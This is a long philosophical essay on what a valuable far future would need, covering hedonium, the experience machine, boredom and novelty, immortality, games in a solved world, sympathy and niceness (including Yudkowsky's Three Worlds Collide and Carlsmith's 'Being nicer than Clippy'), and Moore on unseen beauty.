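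Hedonists can also try to explain why hedonium appeals to almost no one. Pearce suggests that people fear losing their identity, since undifferentiated bliss would not feel like *me*. He points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. Our intuitions may also be biased in the way Moore warned about. Repetition usually dulls pleasure in our own lives, so when we picture the climber's millionth summit, we probably picture someone a little tired of it.

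Pearce does not want a hedonium future. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, also titled *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks that preventing suffering is all that ultimately matters. He hopes for "gradients of bliss", in which moods range from very good to sublime but still dip when something goes less well. He argues that intelligence depends on responding differently to better and worse, and that a mind in uniform bliss would have nothing to guide its choices. This is a good reason to keep some variation in minds that have work to do, but it doesn't count against hedonium maintained by unconscious machines.

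### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart considered a milder form of the problem early in the twentieth century. He compared a magnificent human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Suppose the human life contains a million units of value and the oyster gains one unit a year. After a million years the two lives contain equal value, and after that the oyster's contains more. McTaggart accepted that a long enough oyster life is better than any human life. In Roger Crisp's 1997 version, which BLTC Research quotes, an angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which lasts as long as you like and whose pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath.

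Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, sets out four ways to resist McTaggart that are worth applying to hedonium too. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so its pleasures never add up to a life that gets better. Hedonium may have no lasting selves either. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* similarly argues that maximising pleasure is not the same as maximising the number of happy lives. But a classical utilitarian already adds up the pleasures of different people, so whether the pleasures belong to one life hardly matters to them.

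Kraut's second and third replies limit how much value repetition can add. Perhaps the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a few years, or perhaps each year adds less than the one before. If the first year is worth 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a human life worth 3 is better however long the oyster lives. Diminishing value fits the climber's case well, since each new ascent could add less to her life than the last.

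The idea that repetition makes an experience less valuable fits hedonium badly. Engineers could build a billion separate minds and let each feel its bliss once. The total value would level off only if the billionth mind's joy were worth less because other minds had felt the same thing. We don't usually think a pain such as a toothache is less bad because a billion other people have had one just like it.

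Kraut replies that goods come in different orders, so that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. For example, a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers. He thinks this needs no further explanation, because we know from experience what mild pleasures and the great human goods are like. That seems reasonable for the oyster, but no one has felt anything like hedonium, so no one can make the same comparison.

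Kraut's remarks on music are more useful against the hedonist. If you were excited about hearing an orchestra with a unique sound, you would be deeply disappointed to be offered the pleasure of the concert without the sound. Kraut concludes that an experience is good because of everything in it, including sounds, thoughts and emotions, and that pleasure is only one ingredient. His view, which he calls experientialism, keeps the hedonist's idea that only experiences make a life go well, but gives a reason to prefer a concert to uniform bliss. A hedonist can answer that the disappointment would end once the pleasure began.

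### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine remains a challenge to Kraut's view, which implies that a life in the machine can be as good as the same life outside it. Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in: we want to do things, not just experience doing them; we want to be a certain sort of person; and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. All three count against the climber's billion years, since she climbs only once. They are weaker against hedonium, which doesn't believe that it is doing anything.

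These reasons are good evidence only if they are why people refuse. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper by reversing the scenario. He asked undergraduates, who had no previous exposure to philosophy according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, an official apologises because "someone else" was supposed to be connected. The participants could stay connected, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real life. De Brigard varied what they learned about that life.

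| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine | Would return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not at all like the life so far | 59% | 41% |

The most striking result is that half chose to stay in the Monaco case. Someone who cares about reality has a reason to leave, and so does someone who cares only about pleasure, if a rich artist's life is more pleasant than their own. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as a possible influence and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. The parallel with Second Life is not very strong, because the other people there are real.

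Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know, whereas plugging in to Nozick's machine might let you keep the experience of those relationships. His own experiments suggested that this difference made status quo bias look stronger than it was. People who stay for their family are not irrationally attached to the status quo.

Dan Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, tried to remove the bias by changing Nozick's story in stages. With the original story, only about one person in six chose the machine. Removing irrelevant details raised that share by 16 percentage points, making the choice about a stranger raised it by another 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between machine and reality raised it by 12 more. In the final version, the stranger has moved between the two without ever noticing, has had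 nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one or the other for good. Slightly more than half of people chose the machine.

Weijers concludes that status quo bias best explains why people choose reality, but his figures support a weaker claim. Only the last 12 points of the 40-point difference come from making the status quo neutral, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's status quo than to their own. Close to half still chose reality for a man who enjoyed the machine more. Some philosophers also object that surveys of untrained people are poor evidence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. The experiments have made refusal to plug in much weaker evidence against hedonism, but they haven't shown that pleasure is the only thing people care about.

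They also provide little evidence about repetition, because Nozick's machine could supply a lifetime of new projects. A person could happily plug in and still refuse to live the same hour for ever.

### Boredom as something to value

Yudkowsky has given the fullest argument that repetition itself ruins a future. In *fun theory* (2002) he asked whether eternal life would be boring and how much fun the universe contains. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) imagines aliens who lack our kind of boredom. Each might spend its whole existence playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious machines look for a better one. He thinks that if the aliens' boredom were instead similar enough to ours, the two civilisations might find each other worth visiting, and each new piece of alien art would differ from those we had already seen.

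It is hard to say which repetitions are bad. We breathe the same way for decades, and nobody thinks this makes a life worse. Yudkowsky allows two kinds of exception. Some things, such as breathing and cell division, are so basic that we can't avoid repeating them, and they support everything else we do. Others, such as reasoning from evidence or caring about other people, are so general that repeating them leaves room for endless variety. A physicist who grew bored with reasoning from evidence and began accepting unsupported claims instead would not be leading a richer life.

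The things we should get bored with, such as particular games, problems and stories, lie between these two levels. Yudkowsky thinks a good life needs a steady supply of novelty at this middle level. He counts something as new if it contains something learnable that earlier insights don't already cover, so playing the same game level with slightly different colours doesn't qualify.

Yudkowsky's example of a conscious chess computer shows why the level of description matters. The computer enjoys its games because each has new positions and strategies. When it gains the ability to watch its own program run, it sees the same subroutines evaluating positions and sorting moves. At this lower level, all the games are alike. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind could reasonably exempt its own workings from boredom, as we exempt breathing. He is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, and he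 doubts that the human emotion works quite this way.

Requiring novelty would be cruel if novelty could run out. *Complex Novelty*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and finds the work deeply satisfying. He has already written hundreds of comic operas, proved new theorems and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. Software in his mind gives him a new passion at random intervals. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because Peer learned nothing new from the last table leg.

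Yudkowsky argues that learning uses up fun because an insight that solves one puzzle makes similar puzzles easier. Your first Rubik's Cube might teach you that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and a larger cube will probably teach you less. Smarter minds use up puzzles faster, but they can also attempt puzzles that were previously impossible for them, as a Rubik's Cube is for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky therefore hopes that people will become more intelligent over time, fast enough to keep finding challenges but slowly enough to absorb what they have learned.

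Yudkowsky cites the busy beaver numbers as evidence that deep problems never run out. The *n*th number is the most steps that a simple computer program with *n* internal states can run before it stops, excluding programs that never stop. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth, which mathematicians established in 2024, is 47,176,870. No single program can compute the whole sequence, so there is always new behaviour that no earlier insight covers. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he concedes that spending eternity on the odd behaviour of slightly larger programs might not feel like an adventure.

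One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that Yudkowsky had described his own boredom and not everyone's. The commenter argued that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they do want something new, such as a car, they want it for the status. Yudkowsky answered that these people's lives look repetitive only from a distance, since they don't eat the same meal every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another commenter raised the harder case of people who love playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times and don't want a new story in every game. A defender of the essay replied that such players notice finer details each time, and that human opponents make every race different.

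These replies save the theory by weakening it. If seeing a film for the fortieth time counts as novelty, as the same defender suggested, then almost any enjoyable life contains plenty of novelty. Another commenter remarked that this is far from the word's usual meaning. Yudkowsky can fairly say that even the keenest player would hate to repeat one race, move for move, for a million years. But that supports only a modest requirement for novelty, which a future full of bowling would probably meet.

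If people become able to remove boredom, they will have to decide whether to keep it. The post *Against Against Boredom* compares boredom to simulated annealing, a computing method in which a program deliberately makes some bad moves so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre solution when a better one is nearby. Someone who had their boredom removed would feel better about being stuck, but would still be stuck. This is a good reason to keep boredom while there is something better to find, but not afterwards. It also treats boredom as a means to something else, whereas Yudkowsky thinks we value novelty for its own sake.

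### Would every intelligent agent get bored?

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argued that boredom is a universal instrumental value, because any agent searching efficiently through many possibilities will avoid trying the same one repeatedly. If so, we might not need to worry about losing it. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument. He expects a machine that cares only about making paperclips to spend some resources at the start looking for better methods, and then to use the best one over and over.

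A simple model shows how quickly the looking can stop. In each round an agent either uses the best option it has found so far, which pays *b*, or tries a new one, which pays a random amount between 0 and 1. A new option pays 0.5 on average, so a trial costs the agent about *b* − 0.5 in that round. But there is a probability of 1 − *b* that the new option is better, and if it is, it pays (1 − *b*)/2 more on average in every later round. With *R* rounds remaining, the expected gain is *R*(1 − *b*)²/2, so the agent should keep trying new options as long as

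*R*(1 − *b*)²/2 > *b* − 0.5.

When *b* is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to 0.5, and searching stops once 1 − *b* has fallen to roughly 1/√*R*. With a million rounds, searching stops when *b* is about 0.999. Only one option in a thousand is that good, so the search takes roughly a thousand trials, and the remaining 999,000 or so rounds repeat the best option found.

| Rounds in total | Searching stops near *b* = | Average number of trials | Share of rounds spent searching |
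|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 11 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The agent makes more trials when it has more time, but they take up a smaller share of its life. A civilisation that expected to last a trillion rounds would spend about one millionth of them on anything new.

The result changes if the environment keeps shifting. Suppose all the payoffs change every 10,000 rounds, so the old favourite is no better than a random option. The agent then searches for about 100 rounds after each shift and repeats its choice for the other 9,900, for as long as it exists. If the payoffs change every 100 rounds, it spends about a tenth of its time searching. A commenter on *Against Against Boredom* made a similar point about survival, arguing that a creature in a changing world can never stop improving. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced civilisation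 might control its environment well enough to rest. Such a civilisation could also prevent many of the shifts in payoffs.

How long to keep searching also depends on whether payoffs have an upper limit. Suppose there is no limit, and the probability that a new option has a payoff above *b* is 1/*b*² for any *b* above 1. The best strategy is then to spend, on average, about 40 per cent of a long life searching, however long that life is. Physics presumably limits how many paperclips a tonne of steel can make, but nobody knows whether there is a similar limit on how good an experience can be.

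The commenter is right that capable agents explore, but wrong to expect this to preserve anything like human boredom. The agent in the model explores when doing so serves its goals, never just because it is tired of the old thing. If variety is valuable for its own sake, preserving it requires somebody who wants it for that reason.

### Whether anyone could enjoy it for ever

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that novelty could keep a human life worth living indefinitely. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play, who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. Some desires matter to us only if we will be alive, such as the desire for a good meal. Others, which Williams called categorical desires, give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or to be a loving partner. He thought that anyone who lived long enough would either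 keep the same categorical desires until they lost their hold, or acquire different ones and no longer be the same person.

Peer's life illustrates the second possibility. He is never bored, because his software replaces his passions before they fade, but it is hard to see what the Peer who composes comic operas gains when a Peer who loves table legs takes his place. Yudkowsky's ever more intelligent people might have the same problem, though they would change more slowly.

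John Martin Fischer questioned both halves of the choice. He argued that we can repeat some pleasures indefinitely if we space them out, and that our characters change a great deal in an ordinary lifetime without turning us into someone else. Other critics think that Williams described one temperament, and that not everyone would become bored.

Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), finds a problem in Williams's account. If Elina has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's standard she no longer exists, so she can't be the one who is bored. If she still has them but they no longer move her, then having such desires is not enough to give someone a reason to live. He proposes looking instead at what a person values. Valuing something involves believing that it is good, caring about what happens to it and seeing reasons to protect it. On this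 view, the greatest danger in an endless life is that the world might stop providing what one values, and repetition is a smaller worry.

Williams's argument is about individuals, and a civilisation can avoid the problem he describes by having children, because every day someone will hear Haydn for the first time. Mitchell-Yellin's worry is harder to avoid. A nurse may value healing the sick, for example, but a good future may have no sick people. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky likewise accepts that a true utopia would run short of victims to rescue, and says that its people would have to care about friends, truth and shared projects.

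### Games and purpose when every problem is solved

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but accepts a rule against it because the rule makes the game possible. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines instantly meet every material need, no one has social or psychological troubles, and scientific knowledge is complete. He argued that people there would have nothing left to do but play games.

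Work could survive in this utopia, but only as a kind of game. One of Suits's characters wants to build a house with his own hands, although he could have one by wishing for it. He is playing a game, because the carpentry is an unnecessary obstacle that he has chosen to accept. A scientist who refuses to look up a known answer so that she can discover it herself is also playing a game. Suits took this as a sign of how important games are. If we would still play them once we needed nothing else, then games, unlike most work, are worth doing for their own sake.

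But Suits's Grasshopper also envisions how this utopia would end. People would come to feel that a life spent only on games was not worth living, and would persuade themselves that the world really needed their houses and discoveries. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* similarly worried that once people can copy an insight from one brain to another, learning it the slow way would no longer count as a true victory. One answer is that people still run marathons even though they have cars. But runners today also have jobs and families that need them, so we can't infer from their enthusiasm whether games alone would be enough.

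In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do in what he calls a solved world. He uses "shallow redundancy" for the case where machines take over paid work but people still have their leisure, and "deep redundancy" for the case where much of that leisure loses its point as well. People have less reason to go to the gym if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge in their heads. Even a devoted parent might find that a robot looks after the children better.

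Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of boredom, which technology could remove, from a life that is in fact boring. Hedonium would never feel bored, so the objection to it must be that its existence is boring. He then describes several things that could still make life good in a solved world. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too readily. Another is the texture of experience, such as the appreciation of beauty, which is close to Kraut's idea. People could also do things for their own sake and give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they adopt the aim of a game.

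The last item on his list is the most interesting reply to the Grasshopper. Some purposes depend on what other people want, and a machine can't always satisfy those wants in your place. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer won't do. Traditions and promises to the dead may work the same way. The friend's wish is real and only you can fulfil it, so such purposes are not unnecessary obstacles. They might give people plenty to do even in a solved world, provided people still cared about one another.

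## A civilisation whose members do not care about one another

A civilisation could consist of people who are conscious, happy and inventive but feel nothing for one another. They enjoy music and hard problems, and they keep their agreements because they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. When an engineer falls ill, her business partner pays for her treatment because training a replacement would be expensive. If she dies, he advertises her job that afternoon. People want company only for what it provides, so nobody is lonely. The police are good enough to stop people from hurting one another.

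If no one suffers and no one minds, it is hard to say what this civilisation lacks, partly because "caring" covers several things that usually occur together.

### Feeling, wanting and predicting

A mother who sees her son fall off his bicycle may wince as he lands, want him to be all right, and know that he will cry if she looks alarmed. The wince is shared feeling, the wanting is concern, and the knowledge is prediction. Each can occur largely without the others.

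| | What it is | Someone who has little of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feeling | Feeling something like what another feels | An air passenger who catches a stranger's panic and just wants to get away from him |
| Concern | Wanting another to do well for their own sake | A donor who pays for malaria nets by standing order and never thinks about the recipients |
| Prediction | Knowing what another will feel or do | A confidence trickster |

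The imagined civilisation is good at prediction, since its trade depends on it, but has no shared feeling or concern.

Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) argues that in humans, predicting other people and sharing their feelings have a common origin. He argues that a brain is far too complex to work out from scratch, as we might work out how a car runs. But because our brains are similar, we can predict another person by putting our own brain into something like their state and seeing what it does. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. He uses "sympathy" to mean that other people's feelings also become rewards and punishments for us, so that we smile when they smile and hurt when they hurt.

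He thinks sympathy began with relatives. Parents could have evolved a separate urge for each kind of help a child might need, but a parent who winces when the child winces will help in all sorts of situations. Evolution could also have produced an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but the brain would have needed some definition of wanting. Brains already mirrored other people, so sympathy took only a small change. It then extended to allies, because people who feel for their friends earn favours from them and avoid making them angry.

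Yudkowsky cites mirror neurons as evidence for this account. These cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Neuroscientists have since disputed how much they contribute to understanding others, but his main argument doesn't depend on them, as long as people use their own minds as models of other people's.

A different kind of mind could manage without any of this. An AI can run a separate model of a person, perhaps using quite different algorithms, without ever mixing that model's states with its own. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that such a mind sees you as a woodsaw with levers on it. Some levers produce coins, others fire a bullet, and the order you pull them in matters, but nobody feels anything for a woodsaw. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might smile at people because smiling gets results. Unsympathetic aliens might keep treaties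 with us for fear of reprisal, and treat one another the same way.

This makes it quite plausible that intelligence can exist without sympathy. But Yudkowsky's examples, such as the paperclip-maker, lack both shared feeling and concern for others, so we can't tell from them which of the two losses is the bad one. His account of evolution suggests that a mind could have concern without shared feeling. Such a mind would have an abstract desire for others to get what they want, which evolution never gave us, but would not feel what they feel.

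### What self-interest can't do

The imagined civilisation is supposed to run as smoothly as one whose people care about one another, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose two traders can each honour a deal or cheat. If both honour it, they get 3 each, and if both cheat, they get 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both honour the deal.

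Repeated dealing gives selfish traders a reason to be honest. Suppose that after one betrayal neither trader ever honours a deal with the other again. Cheating then gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later deal. If there is a probability *p* of another deal after each one, the expected number of later deals is *p*/(1 − *p*), so honesty pays when

2*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ ½.

A trader who is about to retire has no such reason to be honest. But someone who values a partner's gains at two-thirds of their own does at least as well by honouring the last deal as by cheating, since 3 + ⅔ × 3 = 5. Concern for others can therefore keep people honest where self-interested people would need policing, and in this civilisation the police are also honest only when it benefits them.

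People with nothing to trade are a worse problem. Investors might raise healthy children in return for a share of their future earnings, but a baby with an expensive illness and a short life expectancy is a bad investment. Adults might buy insurance against becoming disabled, but that gives them no reason to fund care for sick babies, because an adult cannot become a sick baby. Even if we stipulate that machines look after these children, it is hard to see what anyone would have gained by building the machines.

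### Whether friendship is good in itself

Suppose the machines exist and everything works. A hedonist will say that nothing is missing as long as people are as happy as they would be if they cared about one another. On this view, affection is only a means to happiness, and an unreliable one, because people who love each other also grieve.

On an objective list view that includes friendship or love, these lives are missing a great deal. Aristotle thought that true friends wish each other well for the friend's own sake. If he is right, the engineer and her partner aren't friends, even if they have had many pleasant dinners together, and nobody else in their civilisation has a friend either.

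To support this view, people often imagine discovering that a devoted husband or wife never felt anything and behaved well only because it was in their interest. Most of us would think the marriage had been much worse than it seemed, even if we found out after forty happy years. But this example is partly about deception, whereas the engineer knows exactly what her partner feels about her.

A better case is a pill that would remove your affection for your children, leave you equally happy, and guarantee them excellent care from someone else. I expect most parents would refuse it. But their refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who love their children want to go on loving them. The engineer might likewise refuse a pill that would make her fond of her partner. *Sympathetic Minds* says that the unsympathetic aliens would have no sense that they were missing something important.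 An objective list theorist has to say that the engineer is missing something important without knowing it, while a hedonist has to say that the parents would lose nothing important by taking the pill.

I find it easier to believe that the engineer is missing something. But her civilisation still has happiness, discovery and music, so on most objective lists it has lost a very large component of value but kept others, and care is not strictly essential. Yudkowsky ranks sympathy above even boredom, but the reason he gives in the essay is that we could never be friends with aliens who lacked it, which doesn't settle whether their lives are worth living.

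### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom wants people to care about one another without relying much on shared feeling. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he defines empathy as feeling what you think others feel, and compares it to a spotlight, which lights what you point it at and leaves everything else dark. He prefers rational compassion, his term for caring about people and using reason to decide how to help them.

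One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. In another study, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people offered about as much money to save one sick child as to save eight, but more for the one when they learned her name and saw her picture.

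Bloom also cites the neuroscientist Tania Singer, whose group trained volunteers to share the feelings of suffering people they watched on video, which made the volunteers feel worse. When the group then trained them in compassion, meaning warm concern without taking on the suffering, they felt better, and different brain areas became active. Low empathy also doesn't seem to explain much cruelty. A 2014 review by David Vachon and colleagues found that differences in empathy accounted for only about one per cent of the variation in aggression.

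The best reply from empathy researchers is that these are faults in how people use empathy, not limits on what it can do. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found that people felt less for eight victims than for one when they expected to be asked for money, but not when they expected no request. Cameron and the psychologist Jamil Zaki conclude that people often choose whether to empathise, and can learn to do it more widely. There is also some evidence that sharing other people's feelings contributes to concern for them. Abigail Marsh's group found that the brains of people who had given a kidney to a stranger responded more similarly to their own pain and a stranger's than ordinary people's brains did.

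This reply supports empathy more as a motive than as a guide. Even if Cameron and Zaki are right, someone still has to decide whom to empathise with, and feeling alone can't decide that. The study of kidney donors is a better argument against getting rid of shared feeling, at least in humans, although we can't tell from it whether sharing strangers' pain made the donors generous. Even if it did, designers of new minds might be able to produce concern directly, without shared feeling.

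### Two kinds of aliens

Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) to illustrate some points about the nature of ethics, and it is a useful test of what feeling for others can and can't do. In it, a human starship investigating an exploding star meets ships from two alien species that have come for the same reason.

The aliens in the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, have friendship, honour and self-sacrifice, and they eat their children. Their ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and kept them in shared pens. Each parent gained by adding more, but a tribe did better if it ate most of the young and fed the rest properly. Tribes therefore punished any parent who held back from eating them. All the aliens' later moral emotions grew out of the ones that enforced this. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same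 symbol.

Only about one child in a hundred survives. The children can talk, and they protest as their parents catch them. The parents love them but think that overcoming this love is the noblest thing a person can do. They could use technology to have only one child each but have chosen not to. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts noticed in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the human crew have surprising trouble explaining why any of this is wrong.

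The Babyeaters would do well on a checklist of care for others, so a future with plenty of love could still be horrible. They may not have much empathy in Bloom's sense, though, since the story doesn't describe parents feeling what their dying children feel. Someone who trusts empathy could say they need more of it.

The second species, the Superhappies of *The Super Happy People*, is highly empathetic. The same molecules carry their genes and thoughts, so they share thoughts and feelings through sex. They have abolished physical pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles among themselves. When they learn about the Babyeaters, most of their crew collapse from sharing the suffering of the Babyeaters' children. Three officers called kiritsugu take command, following a tradition of people who suppressed their own emotions to help others more skilfully.

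The Superhappies feel human suffering too, and want it to stop. Akon, who leads the human crew, objects that people have chosen to live with pain. The kiritsugu he is talking to answers that this "matters less to our values than to yours". She adds that human children have made no such choice, because a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to end.

Akon also suggests that the Superhappies must see some value in pain, since they hurt when others hurt. She denies it, explaining that they have a simple, general ability to feel what others feel and never thought it worth complicating that ability to leave out pain. If they ever met a species they couldn't repair, they would stop sharing its pain and give themselves an urge to relieve it instead.

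Bloom recommends roughly that exchange, but it would not make humans any safer. Beings that want to relieve pain, but don't care whether the sufferer wants relief, would still try to change us. Bloom could answer that rational compassion includes respect for people's choices, but then that respect would be protecting us in a way that neither shared feeling nor concern for welfare can.

In *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies propose a compromise. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious. In return, humans and Superhappies would also have extra babies and eat most of them before that stage. Humans and Babyeaters would give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and the Superhappies would learn to make art and jokes. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, so they plan to force the changes on them, and they begin by destroying the Babyeater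 ship.

Some readers thought the Superhappies were right, and a few said they would take the deal. Another commenter on *The Super Happy People* noticed a double standard. The Superhappies have put off removing their own shared pain because it would be complicated, but humans could say the same about theirs, since nobody knows how to remove it without damaging other things people value. The humans also apply a double standard, as Akon admits that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than the humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters, whom they had not thought of compensating.

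Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change. In the other, the crew cut the only route to Earth by blowing up the star of an inhabited human system before everyone there can escape. The story makes it easier to see that sharing a person's pain is different from respecting what they want, though it isn't evidence that anyone would behave this way.

### Being nice to people who like paperclips

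In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) treats this kind of respect as a part of goodness in its own right. Clippy is the AI that wants only paperclips and would make them out of people if it could. Carlsmith notes, as Pearce did, that classical utilitarians would want our atoms too, for hedonium. He thinks decent people differ from both in more than what they would make out of matter. A nice agent, as he uses the word, gives some weight to what others want just because they want it, so the fact that aliens don't want to die is a reason not to kill them.

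Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. Niceness is more limited and includes leaving others alone in their own space, keeping fair terms with them, and helping them when that takes little sacrifice.

Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on making paperclips and keep them in neat boxes in their gardens. Hardly anyone in a liberal society would want to stop them, any more than they would want to stop people collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith calls a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs "meddling". By this standard the Superhappies meddle when they insist on curing adults of embarrassment. But owning a garden doesn't entitle anyone to torture a child in it, so Carlsmith can object to the Babyeaters without objecting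 to everyone with strange values.

Suppose the paperclip-lovers gradually and honestly become the most powerful group, and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips while everyone else has a large, safe garden. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it would be a very different kind of wrong from murder, more like losing a race for empty land than being invaded, and would not justify the same violence in response.

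The hardest problem for this view is deciding where the boundaries are. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that parents tell children what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, all without their consent. We distinguish these things from abuse by how much harm they do, and people disagree bitterly about harm. The Superhappies' argument about children rests on such a disagreement, since they think letting a child feel pain is abuse. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, took no firm position but listed reasons why some people doubt that boundaries will stay enforceable. For instance, people might become able to create sentient minds on a home computer, or build machines that are easier to release than to stop. Carlsmith had already accepted that nobody may abuse digital minds at home, but enforcing that rule might require a good deal of monitoring of what people do in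 private.

Wei Dai, a third commenter, would delay giving AIs with different values a share of the future, because we could hand over resources later, after more thought, but might not be able to get them back. Carlsmith replied that the programmers of a powerful AI could use the same argument to deny the rest of humanity a share.

Carlsmith is unusually open to extending tolerance to agents that may not be sentient. He takes consciousness seriously but suspects that our concept of it may not survive closer study. He also imagines aliens who conclude that we don't count because we lack some other feature of minds that they care about. We would still want them to leave us alone. Many of the reasons for keeping the peace, such as the benefits of cooperation, also don't depend on what the other side feels. He is much happier to use something like consciousness as the test for what we build in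 our own territory.

These reasons are strongest for agents that can make and keep agreements. They give weaker support to the claim that breaking a promise to an unconscious agent would wrong it, which is what sentientists and their critics disagree about. Carlsmith's view is tentative, and he admits he would still need to explain why it is all right to own a laptop but not a slave. His best guess is that agency and cognitive sophistication matter, along with whether the agent would have been a good cooperation partner in other circumstances.

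The engineer and her partner are not nice in Carlsmith's sense, because they respect each other only when it pays. They could give real weight to each other's wishes and still feel no affection. They would then be more likely to keep their promises on the last deal, and the sick baby might even get care, but they still wouldn't be friends. Carlsmith agrees that niceness isn't enough for a good future. A society could respect everyone's property and pass all its laws democratically while love, joy, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. He thinks these things will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them.

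## A beautiful world that no one sees, and a future without art

A future could lack any experience of beauty in two ways. It might have waterfalls and cathedrals but no one to see them, or it might have conscious people who can see a waterfall but don't find it beautiful. The first future has value only if beauty is valuable even when no one perceives it. The second raises the more practical question of how much people would lose if they had everything else but could not perceive beauty.

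### Moore's two worlds

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that unseen beauty was worth nothing. Moore quotes him in *Hedonism* (1903), another chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Sidgwick accepted that an artist may work without thinking about who will see the result, and that a standard of beauty may be valid for all minds. But he said that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought that, on reflection, we have reason to pursue beauty only so far as it contributes to human happiness or to the excellence of human life.

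Moore replied that he did think it rational. He asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No one has ever lived in either world, and no one ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that we should do what we could to produce it.

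Anyone who agrees with Moore has to give unseen beauty some final value, but it may be very little. He conceded that our real choices always affect conscious beings in ways that matter more than mere beauty. He also called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of seeing it, so even in 1903 he would have thought that a galaxy full of cathedrals with no one to see them lacked almost all the value it could have had.

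A tiny value can still add up when the future is very large. If a sunset that no one sees is worth a millionth of one that somebody enjoys, a trillion unseen sunsets are worth as much as a million enjoyed ones. The universe contains far more stars and nebulae than anyone will ever look at, so a civilisation that dismantled them to power happy minds would destroy something of considerable value. Few people who prefer Moore's beautiful world mean to accept this conclusion.

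Moore's instructions are also hard to follow. Picturing mountains at sunset means picturing how they look from somewhere, which puts a spectator back into the scene. We may prefer the beautiful world only because we would rather look at it. Moore also fills the ugly world with whatever is "most disgusting to us", which another species, such as a dung beetle, might prefer. The choice also requires no sacrifice. Someone who has to throw away one of two pictures will probably keep the prettier one, even if they never plan to look at it again. A harder test is whether you would put up with an hour of toothache so that the beautiful world existed instead of the ugly one.

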